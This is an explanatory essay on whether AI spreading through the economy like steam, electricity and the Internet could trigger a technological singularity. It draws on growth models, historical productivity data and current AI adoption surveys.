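# Could AI that spreads through every sector, as the Internet did, lead to a technological singularity?

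## What is the argument, and what would count as a singularity?

A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors of the economy use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those sectors. Steam engines, electricity and the Internet are standard examples, and many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become another. Some also argue that the spread of AI would set off a technological singularity, a point at which technological progress becomes so fast that it is unlike anything experienced before.

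In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three tests that define a general-purpose technology. As Jovanovic and Rousseau restate them, the technology should reach most sectors, keep improving and so keep lowering costs for its users, and make further invention easier. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) applies much the same tests and produces a broad list that includes the factory system, chemical engineering and semiconductors. The Board links such technologies to sustained economic growth, which is much less than runaway growth.

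Diffusion is the spread of a technology among people, firms and tasks, from first access to deep use. If every accountancy firm in a country used AI only to polish its letters, adoption among firms would be complete, but the automation share, the fraction of tasks that machines do in place of people, might be close to zero. The argument about runaway growth depends on the automation share, so counting users or firms cannot settle it.

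### What people mean by a singularity

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993) quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and added that von Neumann apparently meant ordinary progress without superhuman intellect.

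I. J. Good, a British mathematician, introduced superhuman intellect into the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. People now use that term for any very rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI doing AI research. The wider process, in which AI systems help create better AI systems that then contribute more, is called recursive self-improvement.

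Good's argument does not show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not if ideas become harder to find or if some bottleneck interrupts the loop. For example, if the first machine builds a successor 10% better than itself, that successor builds one 5% better, and the gains keep halving, then every machine builds a better one, as Good said, but the total improvement levels off at about 21%.

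Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, defined the singularity mainly by what people could foresee, as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In his comparison with evolution, animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through the possibilities in their heads. Superhuman minds would have a similar advantage over people. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if such minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Without them, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed, so AI that reached every office but stayed at or below human ability would not have counted as a singularity.

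Prediction might not fail altogether. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* argued that people might be like ants to such minds and still predict parts of their behaviour.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress itself doubles about every decade. If that trend continued, the twenty-first century would see some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. Kurzweil defines the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Growth rates remain finite in his mathematics, as he wrote in 2001 and again in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The change would be a rupture only from the perspective of people whose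 own minds had not sped up.

Economists look at output instead. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used the word for a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which economic growth would accelerate sharply, and devised tests of whether the United States was close to it. An intelligence explosion would not necessarily push an economy across that boundary. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider an AI whose ability at cognitive tasks goes to infinity. If production also needs physical tasks, and extra thinking cannot replace them, the direct effect on output could be modest. In that case, growth would become explosive only if the AI also found ways to make the physical tasks vastly more productive.

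In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek sort the possible outcomes by how AI would change the growth rate. AI could lower the rate. It could raise the rate permanently, as the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. It could make the rate climb without limit, which they call a Type I growth explosion. The last possibility, and the only one that is a singularity in the mathematical sense, is a Type II explosion, in which the rate climbs so fast that output becomes infinite at a definite date.

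### Steady growth, rising growth and infinity

Which of these paths technology follows depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Here, the elasticity measures how much faster technology improves when its level is 1% higher and nothing else has changed. If it improves 1% faster, the elasticity is 1 and technology grows at a constant percentage rate, which is exponential growth. As technology advances, the growth rate falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the latter case a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

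Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the usual equation, written here with slightly different letters: dy/dt = k × y^r, where y is the level, dy/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant and r is the elasticity. The table shows the growth of a quantity that starts at 1 and at first grows by 2% a year, under three values of r.

| Year | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 (steady 2%) | Elasticity 2 |
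|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 45 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 49 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

In the right-hand column, the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity. It is 2% when the quantity is 1, 4% when it is 2, and 20% when it is 10. The solution is y = 1/(1 − 0.02t), a hyperbola. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the one after that 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years before the denominator reaches zero.

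Growth at a constant rate, however fast, never becomes infinite at a finite date. At 2% a year, a quantity grows about 2.7-fold in 50 years. At 30% a year, the rate above which economic reports usually speak of explosive growth, output would double about every two years and eight months. People living through that could reasonably call it a break with earlier experience, but output would still be finite at every date. (Some authors instead use "explosive growth" to mean growth whose rate keeps rising.) An exponential curve also has no "knee", the point where Kurzweil describes it as suddenly turning upward. It grows by the same percentage each year, and the apparent bend moves when the scale of the graph changes.

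Even with an elasticity above 1, a singularity may also be distant or never come. Under the equation, a quantity that starts out growing at 2% a year becomes infinite in year 50 if the elasticity is 2, in year 100 if it is 1.5, and in year 500 if it is 1.1. If the elasticity falls towards 1 as technology advances, the quantity may never become infinite. Ord gives the example dy/dt = y × log(y), which produces a double exponential that overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

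Ord's more serious objection is that feedback takes time. Each new AI system has to be designed and trained, so the gains compound in steps. If the quantity in the right-hand column compounds once a year instead of continuously, it is about 18 in year 50 and passes a million in year 57, but it never becomes infinite. The difference would hardly matter to somebody living in year 57. Ord proves that a feedback loop of this kind reaches infinity only if the time for each round shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. He thinks it highly unlikely that any real loop could do that.

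A hyperbola fitted world population well and then failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated the curve to predict that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a day chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. That date has now passed, with some eight billion people alive. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2023. When growth is hyperbolic, one divided by the population falls in a straight line towards zero. It very nearly did so from about 1800 to 2000, on course to reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 the points bend away from the line. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had already noticed that the population growth rate peaked in 1970. Their own fit became infinite in about 2052, which they interpreted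 as a sign of an abrupt transition to a new regime.

An economy on such a path would run short of energy, materials or time long before its output became infinite. Ord therefore reads the infinity as physicists often do, as a sign of where the model must break down and something left out of it must take over. The model can still be useful, because a hyperbola could describe AI progress well for only a few years and still cover an enormous range of capability before the curve flattened. To count as a singularity, the growth rate before that point would have to keep rising because technology has advanced, and go far beyond anything in the historical record. A lasting increase from 2% to 3% a year would not qualify, though it would be very important economically.

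### The argument in five steps

The case that widespread AI would bring about such an acceleration runs as follows.

1. AI spreads to every sector of the economy.
2. It does tasks there in place of people, and research is among those tasks.
3. The gains pay for better AI and help to produce it.
4. This feedback outruns diminishing returns to research, the tendency of each further improvement to need more research effort than the last.
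5. No scarce task or input holds the process back.

Wide use establishes only the first step of the argument. The Internet also reached most sectors, and in 1993 Vinge thought it might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

Replacing people matters more than helping them because growth then no longer depends on how quickly the number of trained people rises. A tool that makes a researcher 20% more productive provides a one-time gain, and output is still limited by the researcher. When a machine does the whole task, a second machine can double the work, and the income from higher output can buy that second machine.

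Cunningham and colleagues note that arguably most technologies feed back into their own improvement in some way. They add up the strength of all these feedback loops to get a total elasticity, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% advance in technology speeds up further improvement by 0.4% directly, because new ideas build on old ones, and by another 0.5% because better AI does more of the research. The total is 0.9, so progress slows down. If AI in the rest of the economy also raises profits, and firms spend them on computing power for research, that might add 0.2. The total is then 1.1, and progress accelerates. The best reason to think that the spread of AI could make the difference is that loops too weak to sustain acceleration on their own can do so together.

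Each loop may also weaken as it runs, either because the remaining discoveries are harder or because output comes to depend on a weak link, an essential task that limits total output however cheap or plentiful the other tasks become. Nordhaus gives the example that people may love their iPhones but cannot eat what the phones produce. An economy could therefore complete the first three steps, grow faster than it ever has, and then settle at the new rate.

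A singularity could also arrive without AI first spreading through every sector. Good's ultraintelligent machine could be built in one laboratory and begin designing its successor before most firms had bought any AI.

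## How did steam, electricity, computers and the Internet spread, and what did they do to growth?

Steam, electricity and computing are the closest precedents for an AI that spreads through every sector. All three greatly raised output, mostly decades after they first came into use, and none set off runaway growth.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 account of general-purpose technologies already contains a feedback loop. They described most of these technologies as "enabling technologies", which open up opportunities that users must work out how to exploit. The electric motor, for example, saved some energy but also let factory owners design better factories. When the core technology improves, research becomes more productive in the industries that use it, an effect they called "innovational complementarities" (quoted in David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*,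 1999). The new uses then enlarge the market for the core technology, which gives its makers a reason to improve it again.

This loop can be slow, because neither side collects all the gains it creates. Suppose that a better motor would cost £1 million to develop and would be worth £3 million to factory owners, but its maker could charge them only £800,000 for it. The maker will not develop it, although the two sides together would be £2 million better off. Factory owners have the same problem, because their new designs would make motors more valuable and motor makers would get part of the benefit. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that markets tend to develop these technologies too little and too late.

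### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Britain then took about sixty years to install as much steam power as it had water power. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that steam supplied about 6% of Britain's combined steam, water and wind power in 1760, 21% in 1800, 46% in 1830 and 90% in 1870. But steam was spread unevenly across the economy. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills had almost half of all steam power, while farms and non-transport services had hardly any.

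Cost explains much of the delay. One horsepower of steam in a Lancashire textile mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines needed better boilers and became worthwhile for textile mills only in the 1840s. The cost then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

Crafts measured steam's effect on growth with growth accounting, which multiplies the growth of an input by the share of national income that the input earns. Between 1850 and 1870, the horsepower of stationary steam engines grew by 5.2% a year per worker. The engines earned only about 1.2% of national income, so they added roughly 0.06 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker (5.2 × 0.012). The falling cost of steam power added about the same amount, and railways added 0.26 points. Steam never contributed more than this total of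 0.38 points, which it reached some 80 years after Watt's patent. Before 1830 it never contributed more than 0.02 points.

These calculations leave out spillovers, the gains firms got from steam without paying for them. For instance, better engines may have helped manufacturers cluster in large towns, and steamships made it easier for countries to specialise. Crafts thinks most such gains came after 1850. Counting them would make steam's effects look larger, but even later.

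### The factory dynamo

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating stations at the start of the 1880s. At the end of that decade, electric motors still provided less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in US manufacturing, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). The share reached about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, passed 50% around 1919, and was nearly 80% by 1929.

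The delay came from the design of factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they mostly kept this arrangement and used each motor to turn a section of shafting, which drove a group of machines. This "group drive" saved some energy, but work still moved through the building as it had before.

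Under the later "unit drive", every machine had its own motor, so owners could remove the shafts and belts and the heavy walls that had supported them. They could build on a single storey, arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them, and alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

Few owners would scrap a working factory to get these benefits. The change sped up only after about 1914, when regional utilities cut the real price of electricity, and again in the 1920s, when investment conditions favoured new plants. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, had grown by less than 1% a year in US manufacturing for three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

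David and Wright found that 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries took part in this acceleration, so its cause must have been widespread. Output per unit of capital also rose most in the industries that had electrified most. But they attribute the acceleration partly to the labour market. The United States had closed itself to mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Firms therefore had a strong reason to hire more carefully, keep workers longer and reorganise jobs, just when new factories made that easier. The surge was much weaker outside manufacturing. Total factor productivity rose by about 76% over the decade in manufacturing and by 22% in the private economy as a whole.

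### Computers and the Internet

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US total factor productivity had grown by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

David considers whether statisticians were missing the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the economy was partway through a long transition. He favours the last explanation, and the adoption figures support him. Computers provided about 0.6% of the services that US businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. So when Solow made his remark, computers had spread about as far through American business as electricity had through American factories around 1900.

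David also describes a close parallel to the group drive, in which companies gave their staff personal computers but did not reorganise work. Many of the machines served as expensive terminals for an old mainframe. Even writing a letter now involved company style sheets, file servers, backups and technical support, which could use up the time the computer had saved. Statisticians also missed some gains. For example, an airline that began to take telephone bookings around the clock improved its service, but its measured output stayed the same.

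Falling prices may even have slowed the spread of computers. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that the price of computing fell about 10,000-fold relative to consumer goods, while the price of electricity fell roughly tenfold, yet firms adopted computers more slowly than electricity. One explanation is that a firm has good reason to wait if it expects a machine to cost half as much in two years.

The productivity gains from computers came in the second half of the 1990s, as the public took up the Internet. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found 14% of American adults online in 1995 and about half in 2000, so the Internet spread much faster than electricity had among American households. Output per hour in US business outside farming grew by 1.5% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 2.4% a year from 1996 to 2001. The table uses Crafts's figures to compare the contribution of computing and communications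 equipment with that of steam.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Even in the years of Solow's complaint, computing was adding more to growth each year than steam ever had. Crafts suggests that the true paradox may be that people expected so much of it. In the late 1990s, computing's contribution rose by 0.92 percentage points to 1.79, enough to account for the whole acceleration in productivity. Of that 1.79, 0.77 came from rising efficiency in the industries that made the equipment, and the rest came from installing it across the economy. The figures do not isolate the share of the Internet, which was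 one of many uses of the equipment.

The surge in productivity growth ended around 2004, even though the Internet kept spreading. From 2007 to 2019, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year, the same pace as in the early 1990s. In those same years, smartphones became common and the share of American adults online rose to about nine in ten.

John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, showed in 2014 that the slowdown began before the recession, so the financial crisis of 2008 cannot be the main reason for it. He also showed that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. He interpreted it as a return to normal after nearly a decade of exceptional gains.

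Forecasting growth by analogy with earlier technologies is difficult. In 2005, Jovanovic and Rousseau argued by analogy with electrification that growth in the first half of the twenty-first century would be faster than in the 1950s and 1960s. Growth over the next fifteen years was well below that. David, who had made the comparison between the dynamo and the computer famous, had warned in 2000 against using it to forecast growth. He thought it showed that disappointment with computers in 1987 was premature, but could not show that a surge had to follow or how long one would last.

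### Why the gains come late

These cases come from Britain and the United States, which were early adopters. In 2010, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long countries took to adopt new technologies, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

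Comin and Martí Mestieri later separated the date a technology arrives from how intensively people go on to use it. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in arrival dates but falling further behind in intensity of use. Because the economic effects depend largely on intensity of use, a fast first arrival is weak evidence that those effects will be fast.

Making deep use of a new general-purpose technology requires other investments. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) points out that steam power brought workers into factories, electrification changed the production line, and computing changed how firms run their offices. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, the need for such investments produces a two-phase cycle. At first, people and money go into developing what the new technology needs, and output grows slowly or even falls.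 Growth picks up once enough of these complements exist. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) lets different sectors adopt the technology one after another, which produces a series of such cycles followed by a spell of sustained growth. In some later models, however, a new general-purpose technology revives growth without any slowdown or surge.

Part of the slump may exist only in the statistics. Wladawsky-Berger (2019) quotes the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who argue that the potential of these technologies depends on "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments". They call the result the productivity J-curve.

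A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce £10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign the business around a new technology, and its output of goods falls to £9 million. The redesign is worth £1 million to the firm, but statisticians do not count it, so they record a 10% fall in productivity. When the redesign is complete, the 100 workers produce £11 million of goods a year. The statisticians now record a 22% rise, although output per worker, counting the redesign, never fell and has risen by 10%. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

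Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated how much this effect had distorted the US figures. With the hidden investments included, total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The wider gap adds only about 0.3 points a year to growth after 2004. Growth in output per hour fell by about 1.5 points, from about 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to about 1.3% over roughly the next decade, so most of the slowdown was probably real.

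A J-curve also makes low productivity growth hard to interpret, because one would see it both early in a great transformation and if the technology did little. The size of the hidden investment can help to tell these apart.

### Two per cent a year

Through all of this, US economic growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out. Applied to output per person, that rate makes Americans about twenty times as rich as they were in the 1870s. Electricity, the car, the computer and the Internet all came into use during that period, and none of them moved the long-run rate by much. (Jones thinks that weak links, tasks that new machines leave to people, would also slow any acceleration from AI.)

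The table shows that these inventions contributed a lot to growth. They probably replaced older sources of growth as those weakened. If so, growth would have fallen without electricity, and later without computers.

Growth accounting cannot settle the matter, as Crafts acknowledges, because it measures what computers contributed, not what firms would have done without them. Firms would presumably have bought other machines. In the US figures, the contribution of all other kinds of capital fell from 0.36 percentage points a year in 1974–1990 to 0.06 in 1991–1995, while that of computing equipment rose slightly, as one would expect if computers had partly replaced other investment.

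The long slump after 1966 also fits the idea that growth slows when the gains from one set of inventions run out before the next set is ready. The economist Robert Gordon, whose argument Kishtainy summarises, thinks that inventions such as electric lighting and running water were easy gains, and that fewer of that kind remain. But the timing fits only loosely, because factory electrification had levelled off by about 1930, while high growth lasted into the 1970s.

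If this account is right, AI could be as important as electricity and still leave growth at 2%. To produce a lasting rise in growth, AI would have to do more than earlier technologies did.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions by how long they raise growth. Some, like the light bulb, raise productivity once. If better lighting makes workers 4% more productive and takes 20 years to spread, it adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth for those 20 years and nothing afterwards.

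The dynamo is their example of a general-purpose technology. Each improvement to it, and each invention it prompts, such as the single-storey factory, brings its own temporary gain. If enough of these gains overlap, growth can stay high for decades. A microscope makes research more productive, so it can raise growth for much longer. It is the closest of the three to the feedback in the argument for a singularity, because better research can produce better research tools.

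One invention can belong to more than one class. Jovanovic and Rousseau remark that a technology that makes inventing easier has, in a sense, spread to one more sector, the one that produces inventions. There is a historical case that this sector matters most. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention" rather than rapid short-run productivity growth.

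Baily and colleagues believe that generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other material, is both a dynamo and a microscope. Their evidence that it is a dynamo is fairly solid. Adoption is rising, though unevenly. The core technology has led to other products, including chat interfaces, coding assistants, software that connects AI to robots, and agents that pursue a goal over many steps. It has also become cheaper. Up to 2024, better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months, and the price of computing power on a typical graphics chip fell more than fifty-fold between 2007 and 2024.

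Like the microscope, generative AI can aid research, and it can help at each stage. It can repair blurred images, fill gaps in data, analyse large bodies of text, draft papers and grant applications, and simulate experiments that would otherwise need a laboratory. Scientists account for a far larger share of the use of Anthropic's Claude than of the workforce. In 2023, about 60 public firms a quarter began to mention AI near words such as "research" or "discover" in their earnings calls.

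All of this concerns use, but the claim that research has become more productive needs evidence about results, which the study's patent figures do not provide. US patents related to AI rose by about half, but most of that rise came by 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The count also covers inventions in the field of AI, whether or not AI helped to make them. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, the 2026 version of the study by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, is a little more cautious in its summary, which refers to "suggestive evidence" rather than the "substantial evidence" of the earlier version's introduction.

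The later version also lists obstacles. Engineers had worked out the fundamentals of solid-state computing by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge came some fifty years later. Firms may build more data centres than they need. The gains from earlier kinds of machine learning are already part of the recent growth rate and may now be fading. If so, generative AI would have to match those gains just to keep growth at its current rate.

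### The longer record

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, agrees that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually. He adds that AI could also be a revolutionary technology if it ultimately supplants people. Farming and industry are the usual examples of change on that scale, and growth did accelerate over the long period that includes both. The world economy took roughly a thousand years to double in the early farming era and about twenty years in the late twentieth century.

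The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in 1993. For most of history nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so better technology increased the population but hardly raised incomes. A larger population had more ideas, which anyone could copy, so technology improved faster and could feed still more people.

In the simplest version, population L rises in proportion to technology, and technology improves at a percentage rate of k × L, where k is a constant. Population therefore grows at the same percentage rate, so dL/dt = k × L². This is the earlier feedback equation with an elasticity of 2, so L reaches infinity at a finite date.

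Kremer also tested this without fitting a curve, by comparing four regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by 1500 the regions' technology did rank in order of size. But four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

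The loop broke from the nineteenth century onwards, when families in one country after another began having fewer children as they became richer. Extra output went into higher living standards. This is why population stopped following the curve that von Foerster extrapolated to November 2026. Machines that did research would matter to Kremer's account because firms could build more of them as output grew, even if people had few children.

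Two later studies fitted different growth patterns to much the same history. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson described it as a sequence of steady exponential phases (hunting, farming and industry), each about a hundred times faster than the one before. After another jump of that size, the economy would double in days, and Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that such a jump might come within a century. In 2020, David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. In his best fit, each doubling of output raised the growth rate by a little under half, and the median date at which output became infinite was 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally, and he noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted.

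Both studies depend on figures that nobody measured. The estimates collected by the US Census Bureau put world population at between 1 and 10 million in 10,000 BC and between 170 and 400 million in the year 1. Those ranges imply average growth of anywhere from 0.03% to 0.06% a year over the ten thousand years in between. Estimates of ancient output are even less reliable, since they are mostly calculated by multiplying these population estimates by an assumed subsistence income.

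Even taken at face value, the figures rise unevenly. In the series Kremer used, population more than tripled between 1000 BC and the year 1, but grew by only about half over the next thousand years, although there were far more people to have ideas. Garfinkel argued in a 2020 essay that the data from before modern times are too unreliable to establish a steady acceleration, and that they fit about as well with a few distinct jumps that had separate causes.

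The implications for AI depend on which of these shapes is right. If growth sped up smoothly because larger economies produced more ideas, then the slow growth of the past fifty years is the exception, and restoring the feedback between economic size and ideas could restart the acceleration. If growth sped up in two or three jumps, there is no steady acceleration to restore, and two or three cases are too few to predict when the next jump will come or whether AI would cause it.

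## Is AI spreading faster than the Internet did?

AI is spreading about twice as fast in the United States as the Internet did, measured by the share of people who use it, and its lead is larger worldwide. But it still does only a small share of work without people.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares how quickly people adopted generative AI, the Internet and the personal computer (PC), measuring from when each reached the mass market. The starting dates are August 1981 for the PC, when IBM released its first one, April 1995 for the Internet, when it opened to commercial traffic, and November 2022 for generative AI, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

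The survey covers Americans aged 18 to 64. People count as users if they answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" or to a matching question about use outside work. The US government's survey question about the Internet, "Do you use the internet at any location?", was just as loose. Neither survey's wording specifies a time period, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month can count as a user.

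The AI figures in the table are the survey's latest and come from two companion series by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The Internet figures cover Americans of all ages and come from *Internet users for the United States* (2026) in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

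| | Generative AI | Internet | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market launch | 2022 | 1995 | 1981 |
| Users after about two years | 46% | 22% | no survey |
| Users after three to four years | 62% | 30–36% | 20% |
| Workers using it for their job after three to four years | 45% | no comparable survey | 25% |

The Internet took about eight years to reach 62%. AI is still ahead if we count only adults, since Pew found only about half of American adults online in 2000, five years after the launch. It is also ahead if we date its start to 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, because its 62% then compares with the 49% of Americans who were online in 2001.

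The economists first estimated overall AI use in late 2024 at 39% and concluded that AI was spreading through workplaces about as fast as the PC had. The 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises that estimate to 45% and concludes that AI is spreading faster than the PC did at work too.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of working-age people worldwide used AI in the first quarter of 2026. When the Internet was the same age, in 1998, it had reached about 3% of the world's population, and it did not reach 17% until 2006, according to FRED's *Internet users for the World* (2024). Working-age people are about two-thirds of the world's population, so even if nobody else used AI, its users would be about 12% of the total, a share the Internet reached in 2003.

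### What AI inherits from the Internet

AI has spread faster in large part because the Internet already existed. An American who wanted to go online in 1996 had to buy a modem, pay an Internet provider and often buy a computer first. To try ChatGPT, most people only had to open a website on a device they already owned. About 93% of Americans and 64% of the world's people were online in 2022. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on Microsoft's cloud, a network of data centres that already served other businesses, and did not have to lay cables to reach users.

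Fast adoption is therefore weaker evidence of value than it was for the PC. Somebody who bought a PC in 1984 presumably expected a lot from it, while people may use a free chatbot just to improve an email slightly. Bick and colleagues warn that equal adoption at work need not mean equal benefits, but add that AI's low cost may help it spread faster.

AI's reliance on the Internet also limits how far it can spread. About a third of the world's people were still offline in 2023, and most of them cannot use AI until they get Internet access.

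### What the surveys count

Depending on the question, the share of Americans or American firms that use AI can be anything from a tenth to well over half.

| Who | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 | Uses generative AI at all | 62% (spring 2026) |
| Workers | Uses it for their job | 45% (spring 2026) |
| Workers | Used it for work last week | 39% (spring 2026) |
| Workers | Uses AI daily in their job | 12% (autumn 2025) |
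| Firms | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 20% (May 2026) |
| Firms | Used AI in producing goods or services | 10% (September 2025) |

The weekly figure comes from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and the daily figure comes from a Gallup poll of more than 22,000 workers, reported in North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026).

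The two figures for firms come from the same Census Bureau survey, before and after a change of wording. The older question left out firms such as a plumber who used AI only to draft emails. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that by that measure, use rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about AI use in "any business function", and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20% of firms used AI from December to May. Most of the jump between the two series came from the change in the question.

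Firms also report much less AI use than workers do, partly because a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. When they weighted firms by employment, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%. They also found workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it.

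*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 32% with a survey of senior leaders at US firms, which gives 78%. Both figures are weighted by employment, so most of the gap must come from who answered and what they were asked, although the trade publication TechInformed attributes it largely to big employers starting early.

Estimates of personal use vary as well. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) describes a poll that found more people using AI every week in May 2026 than Bick and colleagues found using it at all. Microsoft puts American use at only 31%. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that Microsoft's measure covers selected websites and apps and leaves out AI features inside other software. The world figure may therefore be too low as well.

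### Four depths of diffusion

An insurance office could adopt AI at four levels. The first is access, where claims staff can open a chatbot. The second is occasional use, where some of them ask it to draft letters. The third is redesigned work, where the office changes its procedures so that AI reads every file first and sends the difficult ones to specialists. At the fourth level, AI settles and pays small claims without anyone checking them.

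Only the fourth raises the automation share. Suppose each employee settles 20 claims a day, or 30 with AI's help. An office with 3,000 claims a day then needs 100 people instead of 150, but it needs 200 if the number of claims doubles. If AI settles the claims alone, the office needs only more computing power to handle the increase. Growth models make the same distinction by assigning each task either to people or to machines. Redesign still matters, because a firm usually has to separate a task from the rest of a job before a machine can take it over.

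Nearly everyone in rich countries has access to generative AI, and use is common but light. Nearly 90% of Americans who use it do so every week, but only a quarter do so every day, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Workers use it in about 6.3% of all working hours, up from 4.1% in 2024.

Evidence that firms have redesigned work around AI is patchier. Bonney and colleagues found that, among American firms using AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Most employers in the occupations most exposed to AI had introduced chatbots, reorganised tasks and created new ones, such as producing content with AI. Two years after ChatGPT's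 launch, the study found no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours and ruled out effects larger than 2%.

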